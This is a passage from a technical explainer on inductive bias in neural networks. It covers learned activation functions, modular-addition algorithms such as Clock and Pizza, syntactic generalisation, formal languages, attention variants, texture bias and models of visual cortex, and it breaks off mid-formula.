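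The result changed when the network had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7. On house numbers, ReLU networks got 42.9% right, and networks with an activation function learned for that dataset got 54.1%. The learned functions were more jagged than those learned for classification. Accuracy also rose with the total variation of the trained networks, which it hadn't done for classification. The images were the same in both cases, so the form of the output changed which inductive bias worked best.

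Neural networks are also weak on tables of data, such as records of electricity prices. A small change in one column, like the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and the networks' bias towards smooth functions makes such jumps hard to learn. Decision trees don't have this difficulty, because they split the data at a sharp threshold in one column at a time. Across 16 real-world datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the boosted trees.

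The best networks applied a separate learned function to each column before the first layer, and they sometimes beat the trees. Plots of their outputs showed sharp boundaries aligned with single columns, as in a tree. These per-column functions changed the architecture as well as the activation function, because an ordinary first layer mixes all the columns before any nonlinearity acts on them.

However, a simple $\tanh(\alpha x)$ with a tuned $\alpha$ also removed most of the disadvantage, so a good part of the benefit may come from allowing more complex functions rather than from the activation's exact shape. Accuracy peaked at different levels of complexity on different datasets, and ReLU did quite well where the best level was low. Teney and colleagues tuned the other training settings for ReLU and reused them for the learned functions, so the comparison probably understates the gains.

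### Changing which shortcut a network takes

Teney and colleagues also tested whether an activation function can change what a network learns from ambiguous data. They made collages of two tiles, an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both tiles predicted the label in the training set, so a network could fit the data using either one. The task extends the red-square problem to ten classes and real images.

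Two test sets measured how much a network relied on the digit and on the photograph. In the first, only the digit predicted the label and the photograph came from a random class, while in the second only the photograph predicted the label. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 32 units used only the digit, and its accuracy on the second set was no better than chance (10%).

The experimenters then built two validation sets in the same way and used each to learn an activation function. They still trained the networks' weights only on ambiguous collages. Networks shifted towards the photograph with the function learned for photographs and towards the digit with the one learned for digits, so changing the activation function was enough to change which feature a network relied on.

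To identify the feature the designers intended, the search depended on someone supplying validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The learned function carried that information into later training runs. Designers can build such a validation set only if they know about the shortcut, and in that case they could also put the unambiguous images into the training data.

The shift was also incomplete, since accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, networks drifted back to relying mainly on the simpler digit. The new function may therefore have changed which feature the network learned first more than which one it ended up relying on, in which case the result depends on when training stops.

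The effect was clearer when the experimenters limited the size of each layer's weights, as expected from how weight size changes the complexity of random networks. It was weaker when they replaced the photographs with house numbers.

### Learned functions and grokking

One explanation for the delay in grokking is that the network's inductive bias suits the task badly, so the network first finds a function that fits the training examples and only much later finds one that generalises. If so, an activation function that suits the task should shorten the delay.

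Teney and colleagues tested this with MLPs that had one hidden layer of 256 units. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned functions looked like sine waves whose frequency depended on the version of the task. The search wasn't designed to favour periodic functions, but it found the kind that Huang and Li had proved efficient for modular addition.

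Some of these networks later got worse on the test data, while ReLU networks that grokked stayed accurate. Teney and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The activation functions that help a network generalise quickly may therefore differ from those that help it keep generalising.

In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) changed the activation function by hand. They trained networks with the activation function $x + ax^2$ on modular addition and found that grokking came sooner as $a$ increased. With $x^3$, test accuracy rose for a while and then fell, but with $|x^3|$ it rose and stayed high.

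The squared term helps because of a trigonometric identity. Suppose a hidden unit has learned weights that turn the two numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$ into cosines of the angles $A = 2\pi k n_1/m$ and $B = 2\pi k n_2/m$, for some whole number $k$. Squaring their sum gives

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = \cos^2 A + \cos^2 B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

The term $\cos(A+B)$ depends only on $n_1 + n_2$ and doesn't change when the sum wraps round, as modular addition requires. The output layer can combine units with different phases so that the other terms cancel. The linear term $x$ gives only $\cos A + \cos B$, which has no term in $A+B$. Cubing gives terms such as $\cos(2A + B)$, which don't depend on the sum alone.

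ReLU fits this pattern, since it equals $(x + |x|)/2$, the sum of a linear part that doesn't help and a symmetric part that can. Salah and Yevick conclude from their results that rapid grokking requires a function that is symmetric around zero. That is too strong as a general rule, because the sine is antisymmetric and works very well. A sine unit can add the numbers and then wrap the total, so it doesn't need the identity. Network width matters too, since reducing the hidden layer from 256 to 64 units also shortened the delay in Salah and Yevick's $x^2$ networks.

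### One function for many tasks

To test whether learned activation functions transfer between tasks, Teney and colleagues learned one for each of 22 algorithmic tasks and tried every function on every task. Each task applied some operation to two symbols, such as modular addition or the composition of two permutations. A function learned for one task averaged 54.0% across the 22 tasks, compared with 19.9% for ReLU and 61.5% for a single function learned on all the tasks together.

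The results on images were much less favourable. When networks predicted the class as a number, a function learned on all four datasets beat ReLU by only 0.4 percentage points on average, with gains on the two harder datasets and small losses on the other two. Functions learned on one dataset could greatly reduce accuracy on another. The function learned on house numbers cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%, although both datasets show the digits 0 to 9. How similar two tasks look to a person was a poor predictor of whether a function would transfer between them.

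### The same search in transformers

The two-loop method takes too much compute for larger models. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a single loop. They trained several transformers in parallel, each with its own random weights but all sharing the same splines. They used one part of the data to update the weights and a held-out part to update the splines. They then froze the splines and trained new models from scratch.

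They searched for replacements for two nonlinearities. One was GELU in the feed-forward networks. The other was the softmax in attention, which sets how much weight position $i$ gives to position $j$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{K(q_i, k_j)}{\sum_l K(q_i, k_l)}, \qquad K(q, k) = e^{q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes at the two positions. The search replaced the exponential with $K(q,k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a spline. Nearly all the benefit came from replacing GELU, and changing the attention was often useless or harmful.

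On eight algorithmic tasks, the new functions made learning faster and results more consistent across random seeds. Models converged two to three times faster on ordinary addition and on nested modular arithmetic, which has problems like $(2-(6-1)) \times 3 = 5$ modulo 7. On the nested arithmetic, the standard transformer fitted the training data without reaching perfect test accuracy, and the new function fixed this.

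The clearest test of extrapolation was copying a sequence. The models were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, and the standard transformer failed completely on longer ones. With ALiBi, a published method that makes attention weaken with distance, the transformer had some success on slightly longer sequences. Teney and colleagues then learned splines for the ALiBi model using sequences of up to 15 symbols, while still training the weights on at most 10. These models did better on sequences of 16 or more symbols, which were longer than any used to learn the splines or weights, but accuracy still fell as length increased. As with the collages, the held-out data determined which kind of generalisation the search favoured.

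The table gives part of their transfer test. Each entry is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the standard transformer.

| Function learned for | Tested on memorising | On addition | On nested arithmetic | On copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | +43 | +9 | −4 | −15 |
| Addition | +17 | +15 | +29 | +13 |
| Nested arithmetic | +9 | +9 | +22 | +17 |
| Copying | 0 | −11 | −11 | +19 |

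Teney and colleagues conclude that the learned functions are very task-specific and that few of their benefits transfer, but their full results seem to show more transfer than that. In the 56 cases where a function was tested on a task it wasn't learned for, there were 37 gains, 13 losses and 6 with no change. The function learned for addition harmed none of the other tasks, and it helped nested arithmetic more than that task's own function did. Transfer also depended on direction, since the addition function helped copying but the copying function hurt addition.

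The experimenters measured accuracy after a set number of training steps for each task, because both designs eventually reach perfect accuracy on several tasks. A gain can therefore mean that one design learned faster, even if both end at the same accuracy.

These results are still in tension with the 2025 experiment, in which one function worked for 22 tasks. Those tasks were much more alike, since each was a table of answers for two symbols, while the eight later tasks included copying, matching brackets and finding an item in a list. The 2025 networks also started from a baseline of only 19.9%, which left a lot of room for improvement, whereas the later experimenters had tuned the standard transformer for each task. Most importantly, the later experimenters never learned one spline on all eight tasks together, which is how the best shared function in 2025 was found. The results so far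 don't rule out a function that would help on all eight.

### Language and computer code

Gains on text were much smaller. On a collection of children's stories, a two-layer transformer with GELU predicted 63.7% of tokens correctly, and one with a learned function predicted 64.4%. ReLU, squared ReLU and SwiGLU all scored between 63.5% and 63.7%. Removing the nonlinearity from the feed-forward networks lowered accuracy to 59.9%, so having a suitable nonlinearity mattered far more than choosing among the popular ones.

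Even when the search started from GELU, it usually found a similar function that was slightly better. The learned function seemed to help more on code than on prose. Compared with GELU, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.13 on Java and 0.01 on the stories. Replacing GELU with a straight line raised perplexity by 0.20 on Java and 0.27 on the stories. These perplexities were measured on training text, so they are only weak evidence about generalisation.

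The functions learned on text usually transferred well between text datasets. The function learned on children's stories reduced perplexity on Python code by 9%, compared with 6% for the function learned on Python code itself. But a function learned on Wikipedia raised perplexity on Shakespeare by 18%, and the function learned for nested arithmetic raised perplexity on every text dataset by at least 13%. A function that suits exact calculation can therefore be a poor choice for language, at least when it hasn't been optimised for both.

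The gains persisted in somewhat larger models. Teney and colleagues learned a function in a two-layer model trained on web text and reused it in models of up to 12 layers and 162 million weights. The largest model reached a validation loss of 3.68 with the learned function, against 3.72 with either ReLU or GELU and 3.89 with no nonlinearity in the feed-forward networks. Training took almost three times as long with the learned spline as with ReLU, but a close polynomial approximation kept most of the gain at nearly ReLU's speed.

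### Evolving functions with language models

Gradient descent on a spline can only produce functions of one number. A language model can instead write activation functions as code. *Evolving RL* (2025) did this for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and selected functions that trained stably and performed well. Vitvitskyi and colleagues instead selected functions for extrapolation. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the models then build on the best programs.

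The search began with ReLU. It tested each candidate function in a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 50 steps on a simple numerical target, such as a polynomial, a product of sine waves or an equation from physics. The candidate's score was the network's error on inputs outside the training range. Each search used only one family of targets and limited how much computation a function could require.

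Two of the functions it found add a ripple to GELU:

$$\mathrm{GELUSine}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x) + 0.1 \sin x,$$

$$\text{GELU-Sinc}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x)\left(1 + \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right).$$

Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that a periodic part in an activation function may let a network store patterns that appear in the training range and recur outside it. This is also the idea behind Snake, which Ziyin and colleagues designed by hand. The explanation is less convincing for GELUSine, because its ripple repeats only every 6.28 units and the inputs to the activation functions in these small networks ranged from about −2 to 2. It is more plausible for GELU-Sinc, whose ripple repeats every 2 units.

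The language model also wrote a justification for each function, and these need checking. For large positive $x$, GELU is almost equal to $x$, so GELU-Sinc is approximately $x + \sin(\pi x)/(2\pi)$. The ripple keeps a constant amplitude of about 0.16 and shrinks only relative to $x$, but the model's comment describes the oscillation as confined to a region around zero. Vitvitskyi and colleagues themselves call the validity of such explanations questionable.

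They then trained larger networks with the new functions on other tasks. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs with no deliberate shift between training and test data. CLRS-30 tests whether networks can imitate classical algorithms, with training problems of up to 16 items and test problems of 64. The molecule task is to predict whether a compound inhibits HIV, and the test set uses molecular structures absent from training. Laboratory errors below are in thousandths.

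| Function | Laboratory error in training | Laboratory error out of range | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.5 | 93.1 | 94.7% | 73.5% | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| GELU | 2.0 | 78.8 | 94.8% | 74.5% | 0.874 | 0.758 |
| GELU-Sinc | 2.2 | 68.7 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 0.887 | 0.776 |
| GELUSine | 1.4 | 54.7 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 0.867 | 0.765 |
| Turbulent | 3.5 | 29.8 | 88.6% | 61.0% | 0.833 | 0.755 |

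GELU-Sinc had the best results on the two tasks with a deliberate shift, and it lost little on images. But about half of its advantage over ReLU on CLRS-30 came from using GELU. GELUSine did better than GELU-Sinc in the laboratory but worse than plain GELU on CLRS-30. These are small differences between single scores reported without error bars, so they are encouraging but not strong evidence that the ripple helps.

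### Why the laboratory winner failed

The function called "turbulent" is the most instructive row of the table. Its training error in the laboratory was the same as ReLU's, and its error outside the training range was less than a third as large. On ImageNet it was 12.5 points worse than ReLU, and it was also worse on CLRS-30, which does test extrapolation. Its formula is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(1 + 0.5|x|) + 0.2\,e^{-z^2/2}\sin(2x), \qquad z = \frac{x - \mu}{s},$$

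where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the values the layer is processing at that moment.

A unit's output therefore depends on which other examples are in the batch. If $x = 0.5$, the output is 0.37 in a batch with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 0.23 in one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. In the laboratory, this could give the network information about the shift, because a batch of out-of-range inputs tends to have a different mean from a training batch. Vitvitskyi and colleagues argue that such functions overfit to the statistics of the synthetic data.

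That can't be the whole explanation, because another function failed in a similar way without using the batch. The Gaussian-Modulated Tangent Unit,

$$\tanh(1.5x)\,e^{-0.2x^2} + 0.1x,$$

had the second-lowest out-of-range error of the functions they examined most closely, 51.9 thousandths, but reached only 67.6% on ImageNet. Both functions rise much more slowly than ReLU for large inputs. This may make them hard to train in a deep network, a problem that 50 steps in a small MLP would hardly reveal. Running the turbulent function with $\mu$ and $s$ held constant would help separate the two causes, but the study didn't include that test.

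A more elaborate function, Symmetric Phase-Flipped, generalised much better than ReLU on some tests but very poorly on another. Its laboratory errors were at most 0.004, and it beat ReLU on CLRS-30 with a score of 0.878, but it scored only 22.9% on CIFAR-10. A low error on inputs outside a numerical range is therefore not a general measure of how well an activation function generalises.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues deal with this by looking for the point in the search where functions already extrapolate better than ReLU but are still simple, and by testing the candidates on four other tasks. GELU-Sinc stood out among nine candidates partly because of its scores on those tasks, so the scores probably overstate how well it would do on a new task.

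## Comparing whole architectures on the same task

Changing an architecture usually changes several things at once, so the effects are harder to interpret than those of swapping an activation function. Modular addition is a good place to start because researchers can work out how small networks solve it and can gradually change one part of the networks' architecture.

### Two ways to add on a clock

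In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. They used 80% of the 3,481 possible sums for training and kept only runs that got every held-out sum right. Each of their basic networks had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network with ReLU. Attention worked normally in one version, while in the other they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the layer just added up what came from the two positions.

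Both versions placed the numbers on circles. The number $a$ sits at the angle $A = 2\pi k a/59$, where $k$ is a whole number. With $k = 1$ the numbers run round the circle in their usual order, and other values of $k$ put them in a different order. The two versions differed in how they combined the points for $a$ and $b$.

The network with normal attention used the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in a similar transformer. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

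$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$, at angle $C$, the score $\cos(A+B-C)$, as in Huang and Li's sine construction. Attention makes the multiplication easy because it multiplies numbers computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input.

With constant attention, the network lacks this easy way to multiply, and it used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the points are at 270 and 150 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the edge. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is on the edge at 30 degrees. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock, except those that fall at the centre itself.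 Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, hence the name.

Doubling an angle requires only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute one, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The method relies on the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

At $t = 210$ degrees this gives 0.37 instead of the exact value, 0.5, and the matching approximation for $\sin 2t$ gives 0.71 instead of 0.87. Together they give an angle of about 63 degrees, which is still closest to 2 o'clock.

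The Pizza algorithm's score for the answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{A-B}{2}\right|\cos(A+B-C).$$

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two inputs are. All four pairs in the table add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock.

| Pair | Angle between the two numbers | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
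| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5. This circle therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, even though the first sums to 2 and the second to 4 modulo 12.

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. The network with constant attention compensated by using several circles with different values of $k$, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced this network's number embeddings to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%. The network with normal attention still got 100% when its embeddings were reduced to the same number of dimensions.

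On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. In the Pizza formula, but not generally in the Clock formula, a small change to the first number's point affects the score in the same way as the same change to the second number's point. The cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two numbers was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with normal attention.

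### Attention strength and width

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed normal and constant attention. They replaced each attention weight $M$ by

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha),$$

where the attention rate $\alpha$ is 0 for constant attention and 1 for normal attention. At a width of 128, networks with a low $\alpha$ mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a high $\alpha$ mostly learned the Clock algorithm, with a clear transition between them.

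The transition moved to higher values of $\alpha$ as network width increased from 32 to 512. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network gives its linear layers more capacity, while each attention weight remains a single number. After several tries, they also found a network of width 1,024 that used the Pizza algorithm with fully normal attention. Making a network wider can therefore change the algorithm it learns even if accuracy stays at 100%.

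Replacing ReLU with GELU gave very similar results, so in this experiment the architecture mattered much more than this small change in activation function. A squared activation might have made more difference, because squaring a sum produces the products that the Clock algorithm needs, as in Salah and Yevick's networks.

The two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues didn't analyse in detail. Some networks also seemed to mix the two algorithms, using different circles for each.

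Seemingly minor design choices also affected what a simple feed-forward network learned: adding the two numbers' embeddings before the first layer led to quite different solutions from placing them side by side.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify the answer. For 9 + 5, both remainders are 2. The numbers that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so it is the answer.

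This exact method doesn't work for 59 because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate versions of these sets. For example, a unit might respond to the numbers 0 to 58 with a wave of frequency 17, one of the frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network. Adding 7 to the input moves the wave forward by $17 \times 7/59 = 119/59$ turns, which is two full turns and 1/59 of another, so the unit responds almost equally to 10, 17 and 24. If ReLU removes the negative half of the wave, the unit is active only for numbers within about 15 steps of its peak, where each step adds or subtracts 7.

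Each such unit narrows down the answer, and the output layer combines units of several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues model the score of answer $c$ as

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell (c-a-b)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and the $f_\ell$ are $m$ frequencies. The right answer scores $m$, because every wave is at its peak there, while at a wrong answer the waves usually disagree and partly cancel. They prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$. According to their bound, 14 frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ to give the right answer a lead of more than half its own score with 90% probability. If $n$ is a hundred times larger, 25 are enough.

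They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including Zhong and colleagues' designs with constant and normal attention. After they reordered the numbers to account for each unit's frequency, units from an MLP, a Pizza network and a Clock network had the same kind of response. In all three designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Architecture still affected this measure. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned every available frequency, which would be 29 for $n = 59$. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer sharply reduced the number.

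The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Zhong and colleagues measured how the network combines the two inputs and how its score depends on the distance between them. McCracken and colleagues measured which numbers each unit responds to and how many frequencies the network uses. McCracken's group accepts that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute their features very differently, and compares them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. The disagreement resembles the one over recurrent networks, where topology looked universal even though geometry varied.

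The more detailed description is more useful for predicting errors. The formula for $h(c)$ depends only on the sum $a + b$, so it doesn't describe the Pizza algorithm's weakness on nearly opposite pairs. Accuracy doesn't show this weakness either when the networks are intact, because both answer all 3,481 sums correctly. The weakness appeared when the experimenters removed some of the circles.

### Two grammars that fit the same sentences

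Clock and Pizza give the same answers on every possible input, but in language tasks, two rules can agree on all the training sentences and differ on new ones.

In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks with different architectures to turn English statements into questions, such as "the dog can bark" into "can the dog bark?" One rule that fits all the training questions is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. This rule is linear because it depends only on word order. Another rule that fits them all is to move the main clause's auxiliary, which is hierarchical because it depends on the sentence's structure.

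A sentence like "the dog that will bark can swim" plays the same role as the red square, because the two rules turn it into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "can the dog that will bark swim?", while the linear rule gives "will the dog that bark can swim?"

Every architectural factor that McCoy and colleagues varied affected how the networks generalised, including some with no obvious connection to grammar. Even LSTMs and GRUs, two similar kinds of recurrent network, had qualitatively different biases. But only networks whose wiring followed the correct grammatical structure of each sentence consistently preferred the hierarchical rule, both for questions and in a second task about verb tense. Like the graph networks with the right operation built in, these networks needed a designer who already knew the relevant structure.

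Later work weakened the conclusion that hierarchical structure has to be built into the architecture. In 2023, Murty and colleagues reported in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that ordinary transformers can learn the hierarchical rule if training continues long after in-distribution accuracy stops improving. Transformers of medium depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones. In 2024, Ahuja and colleagues found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that transformers trained as language models consistently generalised hierarchically, while those trained with several other objectives often didn't. The same architecture can therefore learn either rule, depending on its training objective and how long it is trained.

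### Formal languages and longer inputs

Tests on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, show a stronger effect of architecture. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 such tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the kind of memory needed to process them. A regular language needs only a fixed number of states. Parity, for example, needs two, to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Context-free languages can need a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved, and context-sensitive languages can need more flexible memory.

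The models were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Plain recurrent networks generalised on regular tasks but not on harder ones. LSTMs could also solve tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or memory tape generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Transformers did poorly even on some regular tasks and were close to chance on parity.

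A recurrent network can solve parity by flipping one stored bit whenever it reads a one, and this step is the same at position 500 as at position 5. A transformer has no such running state, and it also receives information about each symbol's position, including positions beyond 40, which never occurred in training. This agrees with Ebrahimi and colleagues' argument that recurrent networks favour step-by-step solutions.

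Part of the transformers' failure came from how they encoded positions. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2023) gave short training strings position labels drawn from a much larger range, keeping the labels in increasing order to preserve the order of the symbols. This raised accuracy on longer strings by 12% on average over the same 15 tasks. A small change to the input can make the right rule easier to learn, so a failure to generalise doesn't show that an architecture can't represent that rule.

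### Linear, softmax and polynomial attention

Transformers can also differ in the function that turns attention scores into weights. Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, compared three choices. Each item in the input has a score $s_i$, which measures how well it matches the current query, and a value $v_i$. Linear attention multiplies each value by its score, while the usual softmax attention uses exponentials of the scores:

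$$\text{linear: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i v_i, \qquad \text{softmax: } \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

Every score includes a learned multiplier $g$. Suppose one item's score is $g$ and another's is $0.5g$. Linear attention gives the first item twice as much weight as the second, whatever the value of $g$. With softmax, the ratio is $e^{0.5g}$, which is 1.6 at $g = 1$ and 148 at $g = 10$. A large $g$ therefore lets softmax, but not linear attention, put nearly all the weight on the first item.

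The results fit this difference. Softmax attention did better at looking up an item in the input, while linear attention did better at regression from examples, where the model sees input-output pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. For fixed examples, linear attention's output is a linear function of the normalised query, so it is already close to the right kind of predictor if the rule linking inputs to outputs is linear.

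The third choice was a polynomial in the scores with learned coefficients. This family includes linear attention and can approximate softmax, since $e^s \approx 1 + s + s^2/2$ for small scores and further terms improve the fit. When training started from the coefficients of linear attention, the polynomial version performed nearly as well on each task as the better of the two standard functions.

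Pari and colleagues then changed only the starting coefficients. On regression, the polynomial version did better when it started as linear attention than when it started as an approximation to softmax. It could express the same functions in both cases, so the difference must come from how training proceeds from each starting point. The comparison covers two specially designed tasks. In Teney and colleagues' search, replacing the exponential in softmax with a learned spline was often useless or harmful.

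### Texture and shape

The best-known difference in what image-recognition networks rely on is between texture and shape. *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested this with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

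Training data can change whether a convolutional network relies on texture or shape. These networks process small neighbourhoods first, which may encourage a preference for texture, and ResNet-50 did prefer texture when trained on ordinary photographs. But when Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label, it classified images by shape rather than texture about 81% of the time.

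Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared the possible causes of texture bias more systematically in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Architecture and training objective had small but significant effects, and data augmentation had a much larger one. Networks trained on images that were cropped less aggressively and had distorted colours, noise and blur chose shape more often than texture.

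Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them with attention. Developers often train them with more augmentation than older convolutional networks received, so a difference between two published models may come from the training recipe. In *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of network with matched recipes. The convolutional network became as resistant as the transformer to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The transformer still did better on several out-of-distribution test sets, including one of repainted images.

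*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang et al., 2022) showed that convolutional networks could match or exceed transformers on such tests without attention. These networks cut the image into patches, used larger kernels, and had fewer activation and normalisation layers. The remaining advantage in the earlier comparison therefore depended on the architecture but didn't need attention. The categories "convolutional network" and "transformer" are too broad to identify which detail is responsible.

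Conflicting signals can also come from different senses. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar et al. (2026) studied networks that combine sound and vision. Adding feedback from later stages to adjust how strongly earlier stages respond changed the behaviour of otherwise identical networks. The effect was especially clear in a network wired like the human brain, which had a flexible bias towards vision similar to people's.

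### Models of the brain that predict equally well

Neuroscientists use image-recognition networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang et al., 2025) cites surveys that scored hundreds of models by the correlation between predicted and measured responses. The scores were within 0.1 of one another, even though the models had very different architectures and training objectives. Prince, Wang and colleagues asked whether models with similar scores rely on the same features.

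Researchers recorded from neurons in areas of the inferotemporal cortex that respond to faces in two macaques. For each recording site, they used 800 natural photographs to fit a linear map from a network's internal activity to the neuron's response. They did this for a standard ResNet-50 and for one trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to fool the network. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

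The experimenters then used each model to alter ten photographs. Using the model's gradients, they made 11 versions of each photograph that should make a neuron respond more, less or about the same. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. In the first monkey, the responses correlated with the intended pattern at 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The adversarially trained model seemed to emphasise the outlines of faces, and the standard one emphasised local textures such as hair and fur.

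They also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the measured responses. Both models had the same architecture, so these two experiments show an effect of training.

A larger version of the experiment used ten networks with different architectures and five macaques (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). The networks included AlexNet (an early convolutional network), ResNets and vision transformers, some of them adversarially trained. All except AlexNet predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but their altered images differed a great deal. Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently controlled the neurons, and their images looked more "shape-like" than the other models' images. For this kind of control, adversarial training seems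 to have mattered more than whether the network used convolution or attention.

The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), which presents the project's latest results, again finds that leading models appear equally good at predicting brain activity. They differ when researchers use them to create images meant to drive a neuron to 11 specific firing rates, some far outside its usual range. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar difference between adversarially trained and standard models, using human brain scans.

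*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* uses a simple linear model to explain how good prediction can go with poor control. As a made-up example, suppose a neuron responds only to the outline of a face, with strength $o$, but the strength $t$ of the fur texture always equals $o$ in natural photographs. A model that predicts $0.2o + 0.8t$ is exactly right on every natural photograph. The smallest change to the two features that raises this prediction by 1 adds 0.29 to the outline and 1.18 to the texture, which raises the neuron's response by only 0.29.

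The same example helps explain why, as the paper also reports, some models with poor control can still predict which of another model's images will work. If the other model raises $o$ by 1 and leaves $t$ unchanged, the first model predicts a rise of 0.2. This is too small but has the right sign, so the model can still rank the images correctly. As in the red-square problem, the natural photographs do not settle the choice between the two features.

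### Can starting weights replace architecture?

The experiments above with randomly initialised networks compare architectures under only one starting condition. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether differences between architectures remain when each network starts from weights suited to the task. Its results are the strongest evidence against treating inductive bias as a fixed property of an architecture.

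They found the starting weights by meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Their method looks for starting weights $\theta$ and step sizes $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L_{\text{test}}(\theta')\right], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

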